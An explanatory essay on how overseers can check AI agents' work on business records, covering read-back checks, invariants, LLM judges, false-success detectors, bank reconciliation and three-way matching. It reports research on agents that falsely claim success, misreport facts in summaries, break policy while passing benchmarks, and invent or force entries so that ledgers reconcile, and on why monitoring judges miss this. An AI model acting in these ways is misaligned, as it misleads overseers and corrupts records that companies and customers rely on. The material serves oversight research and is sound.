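A company's live database has no correct copy to compare it with. Other people also change the records while the agent works, so comparing the whole database before and after would show their changes mixed with the agent's. But parts of the method still work.

The simplest check is to read the record back. After the agent writes to a booking, a program fetches the booking again and compares the field with the guest's request. This would catch both the empty request field and the employee's missing permission. Microsoft recommends that agents verify the state before reporting success, but ordinary code is safer than the agent, which may skip the check or misreport the result. The program should read from an up-to-date copy of the database. Reading back doesn't catch a misunderstanding, because if the agent has the wrong booking reference, the program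 will check that same booking and find the entry there.

A *postcondition* is a condition that must hold once the task is complete, such as the restored connection in τ²-bench. For the chair invoice, the postconditions might be that it has no balance left, that exactly one payment refers to it, and that the payment went to the account number on file for the supplier. An overseer can write these once and apply them to every invoice, without working out the right answer for each.

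An *invariant* is a rule that must always hold, whatever the task. Li and colleagues show a run in which a customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay $210. Company policy allowed such customers two payment arrangements in 12 months, but the agent granted her a third just after reading that she had already had two. Every tool call succeeded, and reading the record back would have confirmed the new due date. If the software had enforced the limit as an invariant, it would have blocked the third arrangement.

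The second chair payment passes the read-back and all three postconditions, because INV2207 is a new invoice with a single payment to the right account. A rule that total payments to a supplier may not exceed the value of the goods received would block it, since the company has $4,800 worth of chairs and would have paid $9,600. The rule works only if someone records deliveries separately from invoices.

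Changes the task did not require need a separate check. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks on business services such as scheduling and messaging, grades agents by comparing the records before and after each task. In a live system, an overseer can get much the same information by giving the agent its own user account and reading the log of changes made under it. For example, an agent that had to amend one booking should have changed only that booking and its ticket.

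These checks cover only what somebody thought to write down. In another run that Li and colleagues describe, a customer asked for an update on her ticket about a missing package, and the agent correctly told her that it was open. But the company's policy required the agent to put such tickets on hold while the carrier investigated. The agent wrote nothing to the records, so there was no entry to check, and an overseer would have needed a rule about missing packages to notice the omission. All of the checks also use only the company's own records, so they can't show whether the bank paid the supplier.

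### Right records reached the wrong way

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the right records. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this when they published τ-bench. An agent that returns an item without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's policy, but the final database is the same as if it had asked.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. A language model then read the company's policy and the full transcript of each run, including the tool calls. It checked whether the agent had followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it did, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral-Large-3)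 failed at least one of these checks.

The violations also change which model looks better. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. If only successes without violations are counted, the rates fall to 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

In one airline run, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and found that she was a regular member, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The benchmark required only that the agent look up the customer and leave the database unchanged, so the run passed. A colleague who trusted the summary might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another run, the agent rebooked a passenger correctly but told him that one of his flights left at 5 p.m., when it left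 at 11 p.m.

The range of 27% to 78% covers more than improper procedure, since several of the six tests concern what the agent told the customer. The passenger given the wrong departure time, for example, had a valid booking. The count also gives every violation the same weight. The model's judgments seem fairly sound. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the model had flagged and agreed with its judgment in about 94% to 95% of cases. But they checked only flagged runs, so the number of violations the model missed is unknown.

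Some rules matter much less than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one rule violation in 48 of 58 runs in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench. That model's most common violation was sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions forbade but which harms nobody by itself. In another violation, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 but didn't use the calculator tool.

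Violations can also be serious, and newer models still commit them. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Of 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 broke at least one rule. In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Across all runs, the most common kind of permission failure was sharing a patient's information without consent, which correcting the records later cannot undo. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those successes, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

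To find such violations, an overseer has to check the agent's log as well as the final records. Ordinary code can do some of this, for example by confirming that the customer's "yes" came before the refund. *MANTRA* (2026) generates checks like this from written procedures, including one for agents that change a record too early, and applies them to the logs. None of the six models it tested on 285 tasks came close to full compliance.

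### When the check is wrong

Cao and colleagues also found runs in which the benchmark itself was at fault. In one, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight, which the policy permitted. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not book the flight, and the run passed. If the agent had booked it, the run would have failed, because the benchmark's designers had assumed that the right response was to refuse and that any change to the database was a mistake.

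Errors in the answer key are common in these airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or description. These include answer keys with the wrong passenger details and others that require the agent to cancel flights against the policy, so an agent can pass those tasks only by breaking the policy. *SABER* (2025) found shop tasks with instructions to use "the credit card" when the customer had several. Sierra, which created the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in all three of the original areas, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, but older results still include wrong verdicts.

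Tests of code have the same problem. In SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to add a feature to a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and two groups reviewed these separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use it.

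The faults make some scores too low and others too high. Some tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject code that works. Some descriptions leave out a requirement or suggest the wrong behaviour. Other tests cover too little of the feature and accept unfinished code. Even when code passes a good test, the project's maintainers might not accept it.

A live check can be wrong in the same ways. If the rule for the chair supplier compares payments with deliveries, it will block a legitimate deposit on an order that hasn't arrived. Somebody will complain about the blocked deposit, but nobody will complain when a loose rule lets a duplicate payment through. OpenAI's reviewers had similar trouble with tests that cover too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents found it in only 4.1%. Both groups looked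 only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would have missed any weak tests among the others.

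## Judging success from the agent's transcript

Many overseers can't check the final records. The records may belong to another company, or nobody may have written down what a correct result looks like. But overseers usually have the transcript, which contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies. A common substitute for checking the records is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the task succeeded.

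1. A program puts the request, the messages, the tool calls and the replies into one text.
2. It asks the judge whether the agent completed the task, and how confident the judge is on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It turns the answer into a suspicion score. If the judge answers "completed" with confidence c, the score is 1 − c, and otherwise it is c. A "completed" at 0.9 gives a score of 0.1.
4. The overseer reviews the runs with the highest scores.

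The transcript of the second chair payment shows no error, so a judge that reads only this has no reason to be suspicious.

### How often failed agents claim success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, measures how common false success is and how well judges detect it. Advani used 9,876 runs by eight models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, of which 1,730 had failed the benchmark's check of the final state.

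Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message used phrases such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it used phrases such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed". Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a hand check of 200 failures, the human and automatic labels agreed 91.5% of the time. Some of the claims of success may still be literally true, because an agent can cancel the right order, say so, and fail the task by forgetting the customer's other request.

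False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but 3% in the telecom tasks. They were about 6% of all runs, since most runs succeeded. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts, but in these runs it tended to write reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

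The telecom customers can see for themselves whether the connection works, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani warns against treating this as the cause. Telecom is the only such domain, it produced only 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways too.

AppWorld allows a test that doesn't depend on wording, because its agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani excluded those designs, along with runs that ended without a status. Agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs. The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder, both old models. It was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

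### Why judges miss false success

Advani gave five judges 295 τ²-bench runs, split about equally among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Advani varied the instructions, sometimes asking only whether the agent had completed the task, and other times giving the judge a checklist, telling it to go through the run turn by turn, or warning it that agents sometimes claim work they haven't done. Advani also removed parts of the transcript, and gave three judges the benchmark's task specification with its list of expected actions.

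The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | All agent messages removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
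| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No set-up exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, which Advani attributes to judges treating confident wording as evidence of success. When false successes were compared with honest failures, the AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30. A judge that recognised both as failures would score about 0.5, so these judges consistently rated agents that claimed success above those that admitted failure.

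Removing the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so wording can't be the whole explanation. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) point out in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that a successful τ-bench run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. Their judge, a Mistral model, labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.433.

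Advani concludes that the judges given the task specification had the information they needed but failed to use it, since they could have compared the agent's changes with the expected actions one by one. But these judges may have lacked some details. Advani cut each tool reply to 300 characters in the transcripts prepared for a different detector, and the judges may have read the same version.

Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. This is weak evidence against the judges because all 200 runs in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

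### Newer judges

More recent models do better, at least when they can see the agent's final page. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) gave judges the goal, the steps and the text of the final page from web agents' runs. The best model built for quick verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.92, about the same as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus. A final page may show whether a booking exists, which helps a judge more than the agent's description of it. Advani's test was also harder in that it counted only failures the agent had presented as successes.

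These quick models still had trouble detecting side effects of the agent's actions, with F1 scores between 6.5% and 35.3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags).

A better model does not necessarily make a judge much better. When *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) put GPT-5.2 into two existing judges, their agreement with human labels improved only modestly. Evidence from live use is scarce. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares a judge with human reviewers on agents that handle real transactions, and its title suggests that the judge caught about a fifth of the problems.

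A judge's errors also depend on which agent it is judging, which matters to an overseer choosing between two agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four judges assess two customer-service agents on 155 τ-bench tasks. One agent's success rate was nine points higher by the benchmark's check, but one judge rated the other agent higher because it penalised the first agent for a procedural habit that the benchmark doesn't check. The habit may have been a real fault, since agents often reach the right records by breaking rules.

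Li found that judges accepted failed code from coding agents more often when the agent was more capable. To test whether the agent's own account misleads judges, Li showed them its final message in some randomly chosen cases and withheld it in others. Seeing the message made no detectable difference to how often judges accepted failed code. Confident wording may matter less when the judge can read the work itself.

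### Counting words and calls

Advani's alternative to a judge is a much simpler program that counts the words and word pairs in a transcript and gives more weight to unusual ones. In its basic form, the weight of a word is f × log(N/n), where f is how often the word appears in this transcript, N is the number of transcripts, and n is how many of them contain the word. A standard statistical model then learns from labelled runs which words are associated with false success. The program takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

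The detector's results look far better than those of the best judge.

| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by detector | Detector's flags that were right | False successes found by judge | Judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At a flag rate of 10%, the detector found 72% of false successes and the judge found 13%, although half of the detector's flags were false alarms. But the two results come from different samples. The detector's correct flags covered 5% of all runs. Since those were 72% of the false successes, false successes made up about 7% of its sample. The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge's sample, where even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could find only 22% of the false successes.

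Even after correcting for this, the judge performs poorly. If it flagged false and true successes at the same rates in the detector's sample, it would find roughly 15% of the false successes, and only about one in ten of its flags would be correct.

The 72% is probably too high for unfamiliar work. Advani tested the detector on several kinds of new data, using two statistical models.

| What was new in the test runs | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, linear model |
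|---|---|---|
| Only the runs themselves | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The domain (airline to retail, or the reverse) | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Advani doesn't say which of these tests produced the 72%. The detector's results at the three flag rates imply an AUROC of about 0.91, which is closer to the figure for familiar tasks than to the 0.83 for new ones.

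Performance drops between airline and retail because the detector relies on the vocabulary of one business. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the linear model from 0.69 to 0.83 but made the boosted trees worse. A company that wants such a detector therefore has to check the true outcome of some of its own runs first. The customers' style matters too. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC of a detector based on text similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.55.

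The labels alone can't explain how well Advani's detector performed. Advani defined false success by the agent's wording and then trained the detector on that wording, but removing the 30 most important terms changed the AUROC by only 0.001, and a detector that never saw the closing message still reached 0.92.

Advani built a detector that treats each tool call in an AppWorld run as a word. Repeatedly reading data without changing anything was a sign that the agent would falsely claim success, while repeated attempts to place an order were a sign that it would admit failure. The detector's AUROC was 0.95 on new tasks. But every run in this test had failed, so the detector was only separating agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which an overseer can read in the status field. The test doesn't show whether the detector can tell false claims of success from true ones, which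 is what an overseer needs to know.

When failures are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that needs only examples of successful runs and combines the transcript's text with tool errors and the model's internal activity. It caught 63% of failures while wrongly flagging 10% of successful runs. A quarter of its flags are correct if 5% of runs fail, and that falls to 6% if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such detectors to choose which runs a person reviews, not to replace that review.

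### Hard tasks or failed runs

A predictor can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell failed attempts at a task from successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. If a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9, its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, because most failures come from the hard task. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

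The AUROC for a whole benchmark combines both kinds of comparison:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

Here A_within covers pairs of a failed and a successful attempt by the same model at the same task, A_cross covers all other pairs of a failure and a success, and w is the share of pairs in the first group. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.2%, so A_within had almost no effect on the overall figure. On τ²-bench, they scored each run only by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the task. The median AUROC was 0.855, slightly above that of Advani's detector on new tasks, although they were predicting failures of every kind.

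Advani's test on new tasks answers part of this objection. No task appears in both the training and the test data, so the detector can't just memorise which tasks usually fail. But it can still learn to recognise new hard tasks by what they have in common with earlier ones, such as requests for several changes at once. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested their predictors on new tasks, and the problem remained. On one set of coding runs, a predictor that saw the first five turns scored 0.69 overall but 0.54 among runs of the same task. On another set, EarlyEval, a published system, scored up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

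Advani's detector reads the whole run, which helps because signs of failure become clearer as a run goes on. In the coding runs, the within-task figure rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report 0.59 for complete runs in one collection and 0.66 in another. Advani gives no within-task figure, but a similar comparison should be possible because the τ²-bench data contain an average of four attempts per task.

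A detector that recognises hard tasks still helps an overseer decide which kinds of request to check more often, but it won't pick out the one bad run among many routine ones. Paying a supplier's invoice is easy, so the detector would give both chair payments the same low score.

### Judges that can query the system

A judge can also collect its own evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this term for judges that run checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files, and base their verdicts on the results. In the chairs example, such a judge could find INV-2207 by searching the ledger for other $4,800 payments to the same supplier, but it might not run that search.

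In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool access helps a judge by having the same model judge runs with and without it. For database, file and office tasks, they first replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state. Across all tasks, which also included web searches, access raised GPT-5 mini's average F1 score from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points. On database tasks, which are closest to ledger work, they were only 1.8 and 6.4 points, perhaps because the transcript already contains the commands that changed the data.

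Access helps more if the judge has rules about what counts as evidence. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that explores the application, then lists what the task requires. It checks each requirement by reading files, querying databases or looking at the screen. The judge can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement is met. It can reject a run only if two separate checks contradict the same requirement. If the evidence is insufficient, it gives no verdict.

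| | Android phone tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted by a judge reading once | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Failed runs accepted by VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% |
| Accuracy of those verdicts | 95.1% | 88.7% |

VeriCUA accepted half as many failed runs as a judge using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the improvement comes from abstentions, which the comparison counts as rejections. Someone still has to review the fifth of runs it leaves undecided.

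A fixed check is still the better choice when an overseer can write one. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state matched human reviewers' judgments on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions matched them on 95.

### Learning from later complaints

For an overseer with limited time, knowing which of an agent's decisions to check may matter more than knowing whether the whole run succeeded. User complaints can help identify those decisions afterwards. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test called FeedbackTrace from 100 real coding-agent sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

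Annotators traced each user's objection back to the decision that caused it. They recorded what the agent should have asked the user to confirm, and the one or two transcript passages that showed the decision. A monitor model then read the session up to just before the objection and had to find that decision. This target comes from what mattered to a real user, unlike a benchmark's answer key.

Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, pointed to at least one of the right passages in 34% to 55% of sessions. Their descriptions of what needed confirming scored between 0.26 and 0.51, where 1 means equivalent to the annotators' version and 0.5 means partly right. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so they might do better in normal use.

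Three of the models did worse on longer transcripts. On average, they found a correct passage in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% in the longest, where a typical transcript had about 86,000 tokens (pieces of words). Sun and colleagues therefore wrote a program that groups the transcript into requests, actions and responses, arranges them by task, and keeps a link to each original passage. All eight models found the right passages more often with this program, in 37% to 61% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 48% to 60%.

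All 100 sessions contain a decision worth checking, so these scores don't show how often a monitor would raise needless questions about a good run. The method also learns only from mistakes that users notice and object to, which would leave out most double payments.

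## Comparing ledgers with independent records

The second chair payment has passed nearly every check so far, and those checks used only the company's own accounts or the agent's transcript. Only a comparison with deliveries, which someone other than the agent records, would block it. An *independent record* is a record of the same event that the agent cannot write to, such as a bank's statement or a warehouse's delivery log. Accountants use such records because a ledger can add up correctly and still be wrong.

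### What a balanced ledger shows

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company enters each transaction in at least two accounts. An account is a running total for one kind of thing, such as cash, furniture or money owed to suppliers. Every entry has equal debits and credits. Debits increase assets and expenses, while credits increase debts, income and the owners' share of the company. When the chair invoice arrives, the agent debits furniture and credits the amount owed to suppliers by $4,800 each. When the company pays, the agent debits the amount owed and credits the bank account, reducing both.

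Since the two sides of every entry are equal, the ledger's debit balances must add up to the same total as its credit balances. A *trial balance* lists the balances in two columns and compares the totals. OpenStax's *3.6 Prepare a Trial Balance*, a textbook chapter, explains how the size of a difference can help locate a mistake. If the totals differ by $200, a $100 balance may be in the wrong column. If the difference is divisible by nine, someone may have swapped two digits, as when $3,500 becomes $5,300 and the totals differ by $1,800.

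Both mistakes make the totals unequal. Accounting software normally rejects an entry whose debits and credits differ, so an agent that posts through it will rarely make these mistakes. The agent can still make errors that change both columns equally.

| Error | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent never enters the chair invoice | The supplier asks for its money |
| Duplication | The agent enters INV-2207 and INV2207 | The delivery record shows 40 chairs |
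| Wrong amount | The agent enters $480 on both sides | The supplier's invoice shows $4,800 |
| Wrong account | The agent debits repairs instead of furniture | Someone reads the invoice and sees that it is for chairs |
| Invented entry | The agent posts a sale that never happened | The supposed customer denies buying anything |

Choosing the right account seems to be much harder for models than copying the right amount. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models the evidence for 118 real crypto-asset transactions and asked for the entries that the organisations had posted. A typical task offered 569 accounts to choose from. In each model's best attempt out of three, the amounts matched 97.8% of the time on average, but the account that carried the main accounting decision matched only 56.3% of the time. A trial balance would not detect a wrong account. The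 researchers work for Entendre Finance, an accounting vendor, and their answer key is whatever seven organisations recorded, so some of the "wrong" accounts may be defensible.

### Bank reconciliation

A bank statement lists the company's receipts and payments from the bank's side. Comparing it with the ledger takes five steps.

1. Get the statement from the bank.
2. Match each line with a ledger entry by amount, date and the name of the other party.
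3. List whatever has no match on either side.
4. Adjust the bank's balance for items that the bank has not yet processed, and the ledger's balance for items that nobody has entered.
5. Confirm that the adjusted balances agree, and post an entry for each correction to the ledger.

In an example from Open Textbooks, the bank shows a balance of $700,000 and the company's books show $430,000. Adding $50,000 of deposits on their way to the bank and subtracting $250,000 of uncashed checks brings the bank's figure to $500,000. Adding $165,000 of deposits missing from the books and subtracting $80,000 of bounced checks and $15,000 of bank charges brings the company's figure to $500,000 too. A difference is therefore normal, and the work is to explain it. SPSCC's *Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation*, another textbook chapter, requires the company to research, explain and correct every difference.

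The bank statement is good evidence of which payments happened, but it covers only cash. It can't show whether the company recorded the chairs in the right account. Comparing it with the ledger doesn't reveal the duplicate chair payment either, because both records list two payments of $4,800, so each ledger entry has a match.

Unprocessed items can also hide an error. An agent that can't explain why the ledger shows more money than the bank may call the difference a deposit in transit. A real deposit arrives within days, so somebody has to check the next statement to find out whether that explanation was right.

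AI models can make mistakes when matching records. MortarBench, a set of mortgage-lending tasks from Columbia University's DAPLab, includes matching payroll deposits to employers' records. The best model gave exactly the correct answer 77.1% of the time. The models missed some relevant transactions and included irrelevant ones. The test gave them the documents with little further help, so a purpose-built system might do better.

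### A $1,200 difference

Suppose the bank shows a balance of $101,200 and the ledger shows $100,000. In May the company sold goods to a customer for $1,200 on credit. It debited receivables, the account for money that customers owe, and credited sales. The customer paid in June, but nobody entered the payment. The overseer asks an agent to reconcile the two balances.

The correct entry debits the bank account and credits receivables for $1,200. Suppose the agent doesn't look for an unpaid invoice and credits "miscellaneous income" instead of receivables.

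| | Before | Correct entry | Forced entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balance in the ledger | $100,000 | $101,200 | $101,200 |
| Agrees with the bank's $101,200? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's debt in the ledger | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Income from this one sale | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Do debits equal credits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both entries pass the trial balance and the comparison with the bank's records, but the forced one counts the sale as income twice and leaves on the books a debt the customer has already paid.

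The company discovers the error when it tries to collect the debt. In July it sends a reminder, and the customer replies with proof of payment. A clerk then searches for $1,200 received in June and finds it under miscellaneous income. This customer has a reason to complain, unlike the supplier who was overpaid for the chairs.

If the company doesn't chase small debts, that event may never happen. At the end of the year, the company may decide that the customer won't pay and write off the debt by debiting bad-debt expense and crediting receivables. Profit for the year is then correct, because the extra $1,200 of expense cancels the extra $1,200 of income, and no debt is left to chase. But income and expenses are both too high, and the company has marked a customer who paid as one who didn't.

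The overseer could have caught this in June by checking the match between individual items. The bank's line would normally show who paid, and that customer had an open invoice for exactly $1,200. A simple rule would require every receipt to refer to an invoice or go into a *suspense account*, a temporary account for unexplained items. Recording the $1,200 there would make the bank balances agree without treating the money as income. The $1,200 would stay in that account until somebody explained it.

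### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

In a *three-way match*, a company compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice before it pays a supplier. For the chairs, the order would show 40 at $120 each, the delivery record would show that 40 arrived, and the invoice would be for $4,800. The software approves the payment if the quantities and prices agree, usually within a small tolerance. It also tracks how much of each delivery the supplier has already billed. When INV2207 arrives, no chairs remain to be billed, so the software holds the invoice even though its number is new.

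Most of the feedback here comes from the delivery record, because it is the only one of the three documents written by someone who was there when the goods arrived. The supplier writes the invoice, and the purchasing department writes the order before anyone knows what will arrive.

The match needs all three documents, and there was no purchase order for the chairs. Services such as legal advice have no delivery, so the company has to rely on an employee's word that the work was done. Even when goods are delivered, a warehouse worker may sign for 40 boxes without opening them.

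Some documents are also forgeries. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* (Thornton et al., 2025) describes how fraudsters alter invoices and receipts with readily available tools. If the same person forged the invoice and the delivery note, a match between the two doesn't show that either is accurate.

An agent can also make two records match by changing one of them. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for closing a company's books, including some that prepare journal entries, clear open items in the ledger and resolve discrepancies between goods received and invoices. An agent resolving these discrepancies might find an invoice for 80 chairs and a delivery record for 40. If it can edit the delivery record, it can remove the discrepancy by changing 40 to 80, and the company would then pay for 40 chairs that never arrived.

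### Asking the other party

In *direct confirmation*, the overseer asks a customer, supplier or bank to state a balance or a transaction from its own books. In the $1,200 example, if the overseer wrote to the customer in July, the customer would reply that it paid in June and owes nothing. The overseer should take the customer's address from a source that the agent can't edit and have the reply sent directly to the overseer. Otherwise, an agent that handles the correspondence could write both the request and the reply.

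Some confirmation requests call for a reply in every case, and others only if the figure is wrong. With the second kind, overseers can't tell an unread letter from agreement. A busy clerk can also confirm the figure without looking it up. Asking for the balance without stating one avoids this, although fewer people may answer. Confirmations take time for both sides, so overseers usually request them for only some balances, often the largest.

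For the chairs, even an honest and careful reply might not help. The supplier's new billing software created the second invoice, so the supplier's books may contain the same error as the company's, showing $9,600 billed and $9,600 received. The overseer would have to ask how many chairs the supplier delivered.

### Agents that make the numbers agree

In 2025, Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, used its AccountingBench to test models on a year of real accounts from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models closed the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but later were off by more than 15%,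 or about half a million dollars. Each close starts from the previous month's balances, so an uncorrected error stays in the books and can confuse later work.

The models had passed reconciliation checks along the way. These checks compared totals, so an invented transaction of the right amount would pass just as a real one would. Commenters on frontpage, a mirror of a technology forum, quote Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones until the numbers agreed. Penrose had told the models not to do this.

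Those models are now old. Newer tests haven't repeated the experiment over a full year, but they show in more detail how records can agree without being accurate.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. For these, the models were supposed to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

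The best model, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Four of the models wrote entries that were much better than the balance sheets they reported. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheet was correct in 6.7% of cases, but when the researchers' software calculated one from the model's entries, it was correct in 47.3%.

Tumpati and colleagues then used that calculation as feedback. If a model's balance sheet disagreed with its entries, the software reported the differences, for example that current assets were $48,500 on the balance sheet but $51,300 according to the entries. The model could then revise its answer once. They tested this feedback with three models on a smaller set of 143 bundles.

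The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models became worse at identifying contradictions in the documents, by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 23 of the 143 bundles contained a contradiction, so these drops correspond to about three, four and twelve bundles. Only the largest drop is strong evidence. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of numerical differences leads a model to reconcile the figures instead of questioning the documents.

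This kind of feedback helps fix arithmetic, but it comes entirely from the model's own entries, so it can't show that an invoice is wrong. An overseer who uses it should first have the documents checked for contradictions, and should accept "these records cannot be reconciled" as finished work.

Tracing entries to their sources was another weak point. In tests on the smaller set, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. These errors don't change any balance, but a reviewer who follows the citation will look at the wrong invoice. Stronger citation instructions reduced the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing all the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, which suggests that the model had trouble telling similar documents apart.

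Two records can also agree because both leave out the same thing. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about a law firm that pays some costs on behalf of its clients. An agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare the firm's list of these advances with the general ledger and check that the firm had classified its costs correctly. The agent reported that the two records reconciled at $0.00. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as advances. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost, and it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

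Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that a model may notice a discrepancy and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Across the benchmark's 160 tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of tasks correctly on all eight attempts. These scores probably understate how well agents do on routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks, set in simulated companies, on which three leading models had scored poorly.

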